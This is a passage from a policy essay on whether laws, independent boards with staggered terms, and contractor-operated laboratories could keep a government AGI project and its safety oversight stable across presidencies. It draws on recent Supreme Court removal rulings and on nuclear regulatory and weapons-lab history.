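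The text is weaker than that. It states a US policy that AI *should not* compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. It doesn't prohibit anything, make an official responsible or set a penalty. Congress often writes this way to express a view. Legis1 notes that a "sense of Congress" clause on commercial spyware "carries no binding legal force", and a statement of policy is only slightly stronger. Courts may use such a statement to interpret an unclear law, and officials may cite it in an argument inside the Pentagon.

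Congress has written a firmer rule about nuclear weapons. Every year since fiscal 2017 it has prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and the fiscal 2026 bill moved that minimum into the permanent legal code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* Anyone with access to the figures can check compliance. The minimum also has determined supporters in Congress, while human control of launches has so far won only general agreement.

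A Senate bill, S. 4113, would set a stricter rule, prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*). The related rules on human judgment over autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. In June Trump gave it 90 days to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put rules of this kind into law through the fiscal 2027 defense bill, while urging the Pentagon to use the technology as much as it can (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important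 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### What an unwilling president can still do

A statute is much harder to repeal than an executive order is to revoke. It also limits how far a later order can redirect the program, but only to the extent that the statutory duty is specific. It does little to prevent defunding, impoundment or the dismissal of the official it names.

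The president can also weaken a mandate while nominally complying with it. An administration that dislikes a testing law can leave the evaluator's job empty, move the best staff elsewhere and publish a two-page report on the last permitted day. It can ask a friendlier agency to do a second set of tests and consider only those results. Much of this is legal, and even where it isn't, the project may finish training its next model before a court case ends.

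A neglected statute does have one advantage over a revoked order, which is that it remains law. If a president in 2029 wants to bring back the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, the administration will have to write a new order and defend the duty again. Had Congress enacted the duty and Trump ignored it, his successor could start enforcing it on the first day.

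## Can independent boards with staggered terms still hold a course?

A law can name the official who must run a safety test, but an official whom the president can dismiss has a reason to go easy on the president's projects. For more than a century, Congress dealt with this by giving such jobs to boards. Members served fixed terms that ended in different years, usually no more than a bare majority could come from one party, and the president could dismiss members only for stated faults. In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal for one board, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning probably applies to most of the others.

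### How long staggered terms hold off a president

Suppose a board has five seats and five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A new president who inherits five opponents gains a majority with the third appointment. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven seats and 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. Scheduled expiries give a president only two appointments in four years, and a majority requires four appointments.

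If a board has an odd number of seats, n, and terms of T years, a seat opens every T/n years and a majority takes (n + 1)/2 appointments. The longest wait for a majority is the product of the two, T/2 × (1 + 1/n).

| Board | A term ends every | Appointments in four years | Needed for a majority | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seats, 5-year terms | 1 year | 4 | 3 | 3 years |
| 7 seats, 7-year terms | 1 year | 4 | 4 | 4 years |
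| 5 seats, 10-year terms | 2 years | 2 | 3 | 6 years |
| 7 seats, 14-year terms (Federal Reserve) | 2 years | 2 | 4 | 8 years |

The wait is a little more than half a term, however many seats there are. A founder who wants a longer delay needs longer terms, because adding seats alone slightly shortens the wait.

In practice, control of a board usually shifts sooner than staggered terms alone would allow, because a new president normally inherits some allies, chairs often resign when the White House changes party, and few Federal Reserve governors stay for 14 years. Slow Senate confirmations delay the shift.

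The same schedule can empty a board. If a president nominates nobody and members must leave when their terms end, a five-member board that needs three members to act loses its quorum within three years.

Staggered terms do not delay a president who can dismiss members at will. If he inherits three opponents and two allies, he can dismiss the three opponents on his first day. The Supreme Court said in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that without protection from removal, the end date of a member's term is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor".

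### What boards did while they had protection

Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast studied the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections and rules on complaints against employers and unions. The board has five members who serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year. They found that the board's policy reflected the Senate's preferences as well as the president's, because each appointment was a bargain between the two.

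The US National Labor Relations Board often reversed itself once a new majority took over. In 2000 it ruled that graduate teaching assistants at private universities could unionise. A Republican majority overturned this ruling in 2004, and a Democratic majority restored it in 2016.

Neal Devins and David Lewis argued in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) that party polarization had made such swings worse. When both parties contained liberals and conservatives, a president could fill the other party's seats with people who agreed with him. As the parties sorted by ideology, Senate leaders gained more say over who filled their own party's seats, and members became more reliable partisans. A new president now faces firmer opposition until his party has a majority on the board, and the board then changes direction more sharply.

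Protection therefore delayed presidents, but it gave most boards much less stability than their founders wanted. The commissions with fixed terms and party balance in Lewis's survival data lasted a long time as organisations, but this doesn't show that they kept to a policy. The Federal Reserve has been steadier. Its terms are much longer, but it also controls its own budget, and economists broadly agree about what a central bank is for, so the longer terms may explain only part of the difference.

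### Humphrey's Executor and its end

The legal basis for these boards was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a trade commissioner, in 1933. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate.

Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The Court now said a trade commissioner was different because the FTC did work resembling a legislature's or a court's, such as investigating for Congress and advising judges on remedies, and so exercised "no part of the executive power". Within weeks, the House added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. Congress later created dozens of similar bodies.

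In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The commission was split two to two, and the Senate was already considering his nominee for the fifth seat. He therefore didn't need their seats to win votes, but dismissing them removed the people who could object from inside the commission.

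Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow the 1935 precedent. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement, took the case and ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, who needs subordinates to use it and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it set up the executive departments.

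Roberts then noted that the FTC today writes rules that bind companies, decides cases against them in its own hearings, and sues them in court. He considered all three executive work, and the Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. He also argued that boards free of the president tend to fall under Congress's influence instead. Lewis had given much the same observation as a reason insulated agencies survive, but Roberts considered that influence a defect.

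Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had settled the matter in practice. She wrote that accountability to the president is valuable, but so are continuity and impartiality, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them. She pointed out that the FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next even when its commissioners were protected from removal. This supports her claim that voters could always influence the commission, but it is also a reason to doubt that protected boards hold a course for long.

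Her best practical point is that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A law may say that no more than three of five members can come from one party, but a president can dismiss everyone from the other party and still comply. By the day of the ruling, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans. The majority had no real answer beyond its view that the Constitution requires the result.

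Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these boards power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it thought presidents wouldn't control them, but presidents now do. Congress needs a new law to take that power back, and a president who wants to keep it can veto the law. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, although Congress granted the power by a simple majority. If Congress creates a powerful AI regulator and relies on the board's independence to prevent abuse, it may be giving the regulator's power to every later president.

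### Why the Court spared the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, stay in office while she fought her dismissal. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency had accused her of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and within a week sent a letter dismissing her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history.

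The vote in *Cook* was five to four, with Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joining the three liberal justices. The Court held that a governor with a protected term must receive the evidence against her, a way to respond and a deadline before the president can dismiss her. It rejected the government's argument that judges can't review the president's reasons. It said "cause" must be substantial, because otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext to install someone more agreeable. It didn't decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and Trump may try again to dismiss her after giving her a hearing.

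Roberts justified the exception by pointing to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which private shareholders had a large part in running. He took the banks as evidence that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and he regarded the Federal Reserve as their successor. Sotomayor agreed that the Federal Reserve should be independent, but asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the principle should apply only to money. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

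Time inconsistency, the economic argument for an independent central bank, applies equally to a promise to halt an AI project. But the Court relied on the banks' history, not on the economics, and an AI safety board has no comparable predecessor from 1791. Congress probably can't get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because the Court said in a footnote that its ruling doesn't suggest Congress could give the central bank regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

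### What the Court left open

The majority declined to define executive power because it thought the FTC's work clearly qualified. It also did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

The ruling did not directly address officials below the top level. If a cabinet secretary appoints an AI project's chief evaluator, it is unclear whether Congress can still protect the evaluator from dismissal, or whether the president could dismiss them directly. Earlier rulings allowed some protection for lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but parts of the majority's reasoning would apply to them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad".

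Companies may also argue that a board loses some of its powers along with its protection, because Congress would never have granted those powers without the protection. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects lawsuits over this argument and over whether boards' past decisions remain valid.

### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools that the ruling appears to leave intact. Congress can require a minimum number of members before a board acts, require more than a simple majority for decisions, require Senate confirmation, and prescribe procedures such as public notice and written reasons.

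Suppose a five-member board may have at most three members from one party and needs four votes to approve something. The president's party can't approve it alone, even if the president dismisses the two opposition members, because the remaining three are still one vote short. He can dismiss opponents in a day, but the Senate must confirm their replacements, because the law on temporary appointments doesn't let him put acting members on most boards of this kind.

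Whether an independent board protects anything depends on what happens when it can't act. An empty board blocks a project that needs its approval, but not one that can proceed unless the board objects. Under a rule that requires an objection, the president therefore has a reason to keep the seats vacant.

The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox. That left two members, and the board needs three to decide cases. It couldn't issue decisions for most of the year, which helped parties who wanted delay.

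Supermajority rules create a similar problem even when every seat is filled. The Federal Election Commission has six members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to pursue a violation. It often deadlocks along party lines, and the accused candidate then faces no penalty. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may damage an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all. For an AI safety board, deadlock is tolerable if it keeps a dangerous model switched off, but much worse if the board has to act to stop a model already in use.

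Senate confirmation is a weak check when the president's party controls the Senate. Procedures slow a change without preventing it, but they give opponents time and a written record to take to court.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, shows how staggered terms can delay a new president's control of a board. It has five members serving five-year terms, with one term ending each June 30. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Republicans' terms were due to end first, in 2025 and 2026, so if nobody left early, he could not have replaced a Democrat until June 2027.

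In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran to 2029. Trump had appointed him in 2020, according to NOTUS. The law allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the email dismissing Hanson gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). No president had dismissed a commissioner since the agency opened in 1975, the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported.

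The commission returned to five members in December 2025, when the Senate confirmed Douglas Weaver by 71 votes to 29 (Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025)). Trump had nominated three of the five that year, which gave him a majority 18 months ahead of schedule.

The commission is now rewriting much of its rulebook under an executive order that Trump signed three weeks before he dismissed Hanson. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the chairman asking how the overhaul, which covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, would affect safety. One proposal would no longer require nuclear operators to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can, and would rely on fixed thresholds instead.

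The dismissal probably isn't the only cause. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress had told the commission to license reactors more efficiently. Some specialists also think the old radiation rule adds cost for little benefit. But commissioners now have to judge each proposal knowing what happened to Hanson. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, objected to the dismissal because it made regulation less predictable.

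### A board that can only advise

The commission has no authority over most nuclear weapons sites. The Energy Department runs them through contractors and also judges whether they are safe, and by the 1980s the public had good reason to doubt its judgment. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to give the energy secretary independent advice in, in the law's words, "the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" (Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). A state AGI project that evaluated its own models would have the same conflict of interest.

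The board has five seats with staggered five-year terms. Its staff review designs and accidents, and it keeps resident inspectors at the main sites. It can hold public hearings and issue formal recommendations, but it can't fine anyone, license a building or order work to stop. The secretary must publicly accept or reject each formal recommendation and explain any rejection. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the recommendation also goes to the president.

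Such advice has had some effect. In 2011 the board reported that managers at a waste-treatment plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington State, were discouraging engineers from raising technical problems. The Energy Department disputed parts of the finding, but its own safety office confirmed months later that many staff were reluctant to speak up. In 2009 the board had warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose the public to dangerous doses of radiation. The laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened the structure. Progress was slow, though, and in October 2025 the board was still sending the department reports about safety at the building, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

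An advisory board needs access to the work it advises on, and the department has repeatedly restricted the board's access. In 2018 it issued an order that limited the board's access to information and excluded many lower-hazard facilities from its oversight. Congress responded in late 2019 by strengthening the board's legal right of access, and the department revised the order.

The dispute has returned, and in the summer of 2026 the board's chair told Congress that the department had denied it unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). An advocacy article, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), reports that the restrictions extend to Los Alamos, which is increasing production of plutonium cores for warheads. The board's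 legal right to access hasn't changed since 2019, but the board can't enforce it by itself.

The board has also nearly run out of members. It lost its quorum of three in October 2023, regained it in 2024 and lost it again in January 2025. Its acting chairman left when his term ended that October, and Patricia Lee became the only member. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported at the time that Trump had nominated nobody since returning to office. Joe Biden had also left seats empty. Lee was still the only member in August 2026, and her term ends in October 2027.

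Congress contributed to the board's vacancies. The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access also barred members from staying past the end of their terms in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Before that, members could stay until a successor arrived, so the board didn't empty when a president nominated nobody.

After a year without a quorum, the board can offer only informal advice, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO. The secretary doesn't have to follow a formal recommendation, but he must answer it publicly, whereas he can ignore an informal letter. The board lost its quorum as terms ran out on schedule, so no president had to dismiss anyone or ask Congress to change the law. The weapons sites kept working because they don't need the board's approval.

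### Would a veto over an AI project be executive power?

Some proposals for a state AGI project include a safety board that could stop it. Under *Slaughter*, Congress could protect the board's members from dismissal only if their work fell outside the president's executive power.

Supporters of such a board can reasonably argue that it wouldn't regulate any company, because it would review only the government's own project. The three powers that Roberts relied on all affect private companies, and he wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". The board would decide whether the project's evidence met a standard set by Congress, much as the Court of Federal Claims decides claims against the government. The Supreme Court left open whether that court's judges can be protected from removal.

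The opposing argument is probably stronger. A veto would let the board decide what the president's own department may do, which arguably intrudes on his authority more than a fine on a company does. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the head of GAO, whom only Congress can remove, decide which spending cuts the president had to make. The comparison with a court is also weak, because the majority in *Slaughter* treated the FTC's in-house hearings as executive work. If the project were military, the board might be unconstitutional even under the dissenters' view, because they accepted that Congress may not stop a president from performing his constitutional role in war and foreign affairs.

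A board that only investigated and reported would be legally safer. The majority cited an earlier ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress legislate, and said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. But an advisory role may not protect a board that belongs to the executive branch. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and can't punish anyone, among the agencies the ruling could affect. GAO is a better model because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short.

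Such a board would be weaker in practice, as the nuclear safety board's lack of access and members shows. Even if the president can remove members, a veto can still constrain him if the law forbids the project to run a new model until a quorum of confirmed members has approved it. A president who dismissed the sceptics would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements before the project could proceed. But he might ask a court to strike down the requirement, or a friendly Senate might confirm compliant members within weeks.

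Congress could combine the two. Its own evaluators would test each model and report the results, and a separate board in the executive branch would have to approve the model before use. The president could fill the board with allies, but they would have to sign their names to an approval that contradicted the evaluators' report. Members of the relevant congressional committees could read the report even if the details were classified.

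## Do contractor-operated laboratories keep programs steady?

Hiring contractors to run public laboratories has kept teams of experts together for decades, but has done much less to protect those teams' budgets and missions. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, the government owns the land, buildings and plutonium and decides what the laboratory works on, but a company called Triad National Security employs the scientists. A president can dismiss a commissioner by email, but can't dismiss a Los Alamos physicist, because the physicist doesn't work for the government. Universities, companies and nonprofits run many other public laboratories in the same way.

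### Who decides what

The arrangement dates from the Second World War. The government needed scientists quickly, but its rules on hiring and pay made them hard to recruit. Many of those rules don't apply to contractors, and in 1943 the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos under a contract.

Today the Energy Department typically covers an operator's costs and pays it a fee, part of which depends on performance. The operator chooses a director, with the department's approval, and federal staff at an on-site office supervise the work. When the contract ends, the department can extend it or invite other bids. A new operator takes over the same buildings and usually hires nearly all the same people, so a laboratory can change managers and keep most of its scientists.

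| Decision | Who makes it | How a new administration can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire and what to pay | The operator | Only indirectly, through the budget and the fee |
| How to do an experiment or analysis | The operator's scientists | Only indirectly |
| What the laboratory works on | The sponsoring agency | By changing the work plan |
| How much it can spend | Congress and the agency | In the yearly budget |
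| Who operates it | The agency | When the contract ends, or sooner by terminating it |

Most of these laboratories belong to a wider legal category, the federally funded research and development center. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of these centers in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Twenty-six are laboratories, and the others advise agencies or help them design large systems. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has run an advisory center for the Air Force since 1946, and its analysts don't need a government-owned laboratory. The category leaves out some contractor-operated sites, such as Pantex, a nuclear warhead assembly plant in Texas.

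A center has to meet a long-term research need that neither the government nor an ordinary contractor could meet as well. It may see sensitive government data and other companies' secrets. In return, it has to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and it can't use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Each contract period lasts up to five years, but agencies can renew the contract repeatedly. Battelle, a research nonprofit, has run the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964.

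The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, almost the same as the year before, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

### Maintaining weapons without exploding them

Three laboratories look after American nuclear warheads. Los Alamos and California's Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia, based in New Mexico, is responsible for most of the rest. The University of California has run Los Alamos, alone or with partners, since 1943.

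For most of that time, the designers checked their work by exploding weapons. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests, the last of them in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary halt, which Bill Clinton extended and his successors kept to. The laboratories now take apart sample warheads each year and look for parts that are ageing badly. They run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, simulate the rest on supercomputers and compare the results with data from old tests.

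This is the strongest example in favor of the contractor model. The government took away the laboratories' main method of checking their work, and the laboratories kept enough of their experts to develop another. But the contracts didn't let the laboratories decide the program's direction. Elected politicians changed the program even though many laboratory leaders had wanted to keep testing, and the laboratories carried it on in its new form.

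The contracts don't fully explain this continuity either. Both parties wanted to keep nuclear weapons, and the laboratories had powerful supporters. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico chaired the subcommittee that set their budgets for years, and secured large sums for the new work.

### A duty to report bad news

Once testing stopped, presidents needed another way to know whether the weapons would work. In 1995 Clinton asked the laboratory directors to assess the weapons every year, and in 2002 Congress required this by law. Michael Bernardin, a retired manager at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says on its website that confidence in the weapons now comes from this assessment.

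The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires each director to assess the weapons for which his or her laboratory is responsible. A "red team" with experts from the other two laboratories challenges the findings, and the director must summarise its criticisms in the final report. The report must also state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and, if so, why nothing else would resolve it. The general or admiral who commands the nuclear forces writes a separate assessment.

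The directors report to the energy secretary by December 1. By February 1, the energy and defense secretaries must give the president every report "without change", though they may add comments. The president must send the reports and any comments to Congress by March 15. If he doesn't, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees themselves by March 30.

Suppose a director finds that a part in one warhead is deteriorating, and the energy secretary has just told Congress that the warhead is sound. The secretary can attach a note disagreeing with the finding, but he can't soften it. Persuading the president to withhold the report wouldn't help, because Congress would then hear about it from the director. Even a timid director would struggle to omit the problem if experts from two other laboratories had already written it down. The secretary's best remaining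 option is to pressure the director before December 1.

Congress has tried to prevent that too. The U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* forbids anyone to "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" a director for giving the president or Congress a professional view of the weapons. The 1997 version applied only to the president's representatives. A 2013 amendment extended the rule to any individual, which should include the executives of the company that employs the director.

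Directors have sometimes contradicted a president in public. In October 1999, while Clinton was asking the Senate to approve a permanent ban on nuclear tests, all three directors testified that they couldn't guarantee the new methods would be good enough to replace testing. The Senate rejected the ban within a week. The annual assessments are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors are equally frank in them.

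The protection doesn't set a penalty or cover anyone below the director. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, lost his job in 2014 after publishing an article in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. He told the Center for Public Integrity (2014) that officials had used classification rules to censor the article and punish him. An Energy Department policy, DOE (2025), lets contractors' scientists share personal opinions on technical policy as long as they don't attribute them to the government, but the department can change that policy at any time.

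It also helps that a laboratory rarely suffers for reporting bad news about a warhead. If a part is failing, Congress will probably pay the laboratory to replace it. A director might therefore be more tempted to exaggerate a problem than to hide it, and a red team from rival laboratories is a sensible check on exaggeration.

The directors' reports can inform a president's decision about nuclear testing, but they don't control it. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests to resume, though his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. If a president wants an explosive test, the directors can't refuse to carry it out on the grounds that they reported no need for one, but members of Congress with access to their reports can check whether there is a technical reason for it.

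### Los Alamos and its own hazards

The directors' duty covers the condition of the weapons and has little to do with workplace safety at the laboratories. Los Alamos has repeatedly failed on safety. In 2004 the laboratory appeared to have lost some classified computer disks, and a laser partly blinded a student. Gallo reports that the resulting shutdown lasted seven months and cost $370 million. Investigators later concluded that the missing disks had never existed.

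The Energy Department had already decided to put the contract out to bid for the first time. A for-profit consortium that included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel took over in 2006. It could earn a far larger fee than the university had earned alone.

The new operator had worse trouble with plutonium. If workers put too much of it too close together, they can start a nuclear chain reaction, called a criticality accident. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, though it doesn't explode like a bomb. In August 2011 technicians at Los Alamos broke the spacing rules by lining up eight plutonium rods for a photograph. No chain reaction started. Over the next two years most of the engineers who specialised in preventing these accidents left, many of them frustrated with management.

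In June 2013 the laboratory's director stopped work in the main plutonium building because its criticality safety program was too weak. Operations restarted in stages over more than three years, during which the laboratory couldn't make plutonium cores for warheads and had trouble inspecting old ones. The safety failure interrupted this work for longer than any hostile president had.

In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the chemicals inside. The repository closed for nearly three years, and the Energy Department initially estimated that recovery would cost about $500 million. The department cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for that year by about 90%, to roughly $6 million, and later declined to extend its contract.

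Triad, a partnership of Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, won the next competition in 2018. The University of California had also belonged to the consortium that Triad replaced. Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the department may dismiss a contractor and then rehire part of it, which weakens the model as a way to discipline operators.

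Gallo quotes the department's 2009 conclusion that new contractors had mostly not performed better than the old ones. That may not be surprising, since a new operator inherits the same buildings, staff and habits. A competition took about 18 months of the department's staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million.

### Who checks the contractor?

In the early 1990s, GAO put the Energy Department's contract management on its list of areas at high risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to big contracts and projects in the department's nuclear cleanup office and in its agency that runs the weapons laboratories. Both were still on the list in 2025. GAO saw some progress but wanted better planning of staff and projects, and closer monitoring of construction costs and delays.

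The department used to supervise mainly by inspecting or approving particular activities. Since 2002 it has moved toward checking whether the operator has a good system for finding its own problems. This saves effort and makes some sense when the operator knows more than its supervisors, but it also means the department learns about many problems from the contractor that caused them. In 2013, the year Los Alamos stopped its plutonium work, an independent advisory body called the National Academy of Public Administration warned that these systems varied in quality and that the department should verify they could catch problems in advance.

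Other critics think the department supervises too much. Three think tanks, among them the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained in 2013 that hundreds of federal staff at the laboratories were double-checking routine decisions. They wanted the government to set goals, let each laboratory choose its methods, and punish laboratories that failed.

Both complaints can be true. An office can spend weeks approving a purchase and still not notice that the safety engineers are leaving. It needs people who know which warning signs matter, and adding approvals won't supply them. Outside bodies with technical staff, such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can help only if the department lets their inspectors see the work.

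### When the budget shrinks

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds robotic spacecraft, including the Mars rovers. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has run it for NASA since 1958, but JPL's staff were still not protected when NASA had less money for the laboratory.

| Layoffs | People |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 530, plus 140 contractors |
| November 2024 | About 325 |
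| October 2025 | About 550 |

The first round of layoffs followed a sharp cut to spending on Mars Sample Return, an expensive plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth. Physics World (2025) gives the numbers for both 2024 rounds. In a memo published in NASA's *JPL Workforce Update* (2024), the laboratory's director, Laurie Leshin, told employees that the November layoffs would leave a workforce of about 5,500, which she called a "stable, supportable" number. She added that the cuts would have happened regardless of who won that month's election.

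The number was stable for less than a year. CBS News (2025) reported that the October 2025 layoffs took 11% of the workforce, which implies it had already shrunk to about 5,000. Hayes (2025), in *JPL layoffs affect 550 employees, including some already reeling from Eaton Fire*, reported that the laboratory had around 4,500 people after that round, down from 6,500 in early 2024. Layoffs over that period account for about 1,400 of the 2,000 jobs lost. The rest were presumably people who left and were not replaced. A new director, Dave Gallagher, said the latest cuts would help the laboratory "compete in the evolving space ecosystem."

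Caltech may soon lose the laboratory. In May 2026 NASA announced that it would open the next contract to competition, citing the growth of the American space industry, according to The California Tech's *NASA to Compete JPL Management Contract as Caltech Prepares Bid* (2026). The current contract, worth up to $30 billion, ends in September 2028. Aviation Week (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin and Boeing had registered for an early briefing. NASA published a draft description of the work in September, according to its *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Competitive Procurement* (2026).

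The competition may not be politically motivated. NASA's inspector general complained in 2009 that the agency had renewed the contract without looking for alternatives. NASA (2026) reports that the Energy Department has opened five of its 16 comparable contracts to competition in the past ten years. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that he wanted to examine overhead costs and didn't expect the process to affect current projects (Miami Herald). Still, a contractor that has to bid against others in two years has a good reason to avoid displeasing its customer now.

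### When the mission changes

The Energy Department can also change a laboratory's purpose without replacing its operator. In 1977, under Jimmy Carter, the government opened a solar energy institute in Colorado, run by a contractor. Ronald Reagan's administration cut its budget deeply in 1981, and its director lost his job. The institute recovered and became the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

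In December 2025 the Department of Energy renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory the National Laboratory of the Rockies and widened its work beyond renewable energy. The laboratory's operator, formerly the Alliance for Sustainable Energy, is now called the Alliance for Energy Innovation. The department also expects its laboratories to contribute to its AI program, the Genesis Mission.

A contractor can resist more effectively when an agency tries to take something away from it. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), in Boulder, Colorado, studies weather and climate. The National Science Foundation funds it, and a consortium of 129 colleges and universities has run it since 1960. According to UCS, an advocacy group of scientists, the foundation raised no objections when it renewed the consortium's agreement in 2023 to run through 2028.

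In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced that the government would break up the center. Congress passed a spending bill in January without adding protections for it, and the next day the foundation asked scientists how it might restructure the center (Boulder Reporting Lab (2026)). In February, a month before replies were due, the foundation told the center it had decided to hand the center's Wyoming supercomputing facility to another operator. When the center's managers asked why, an official replied, "Because NSF has said so."

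The consortium sued and won a temporary order in June stopping the transfer. Judge R. Brooke Jackson found that the foundation had never criticised how the consortium ran the facility (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the foundation had probably acted illegally because it gave no reason and ignored its own process for consulting the public. Jackson also thought a political dispute between Trump and Colorado might have motivated the decision. The consortium now alleges that new evidence shows it did, and is asking the court to make the order permanent (Booth, *New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled*, 2026).

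The consortium won the supercomputer case under a general law that requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, not under its contract. It holds legal title to the facility, but its agreements let the foundation order a transfer. The contract still mattered because it gave the consortium staff, money and obligations of its own to lose, and therefore standing to sue. USAID's employees had no such organisation to support them.

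The order to stop the transfer came too late to keep some of the staff. By June the consortium had lost eight people who worked on its computing systems and 16 from its other laboratories. The foundation could also try the transfer again with a better explanation, or wait for the agreement to end in 2028.

### If an AI company ran the laboratory

A state AGI project would have a strong reason to use a contractor-operated laboratory, because leading AI researchers earn many times the top civil service salary and a contractor could pay them what they expect. A new administration would also find it harder to dismiss the team. But the most likely contractors are the companies that already build the most advanced models, and they differ from the University of California in important ways.

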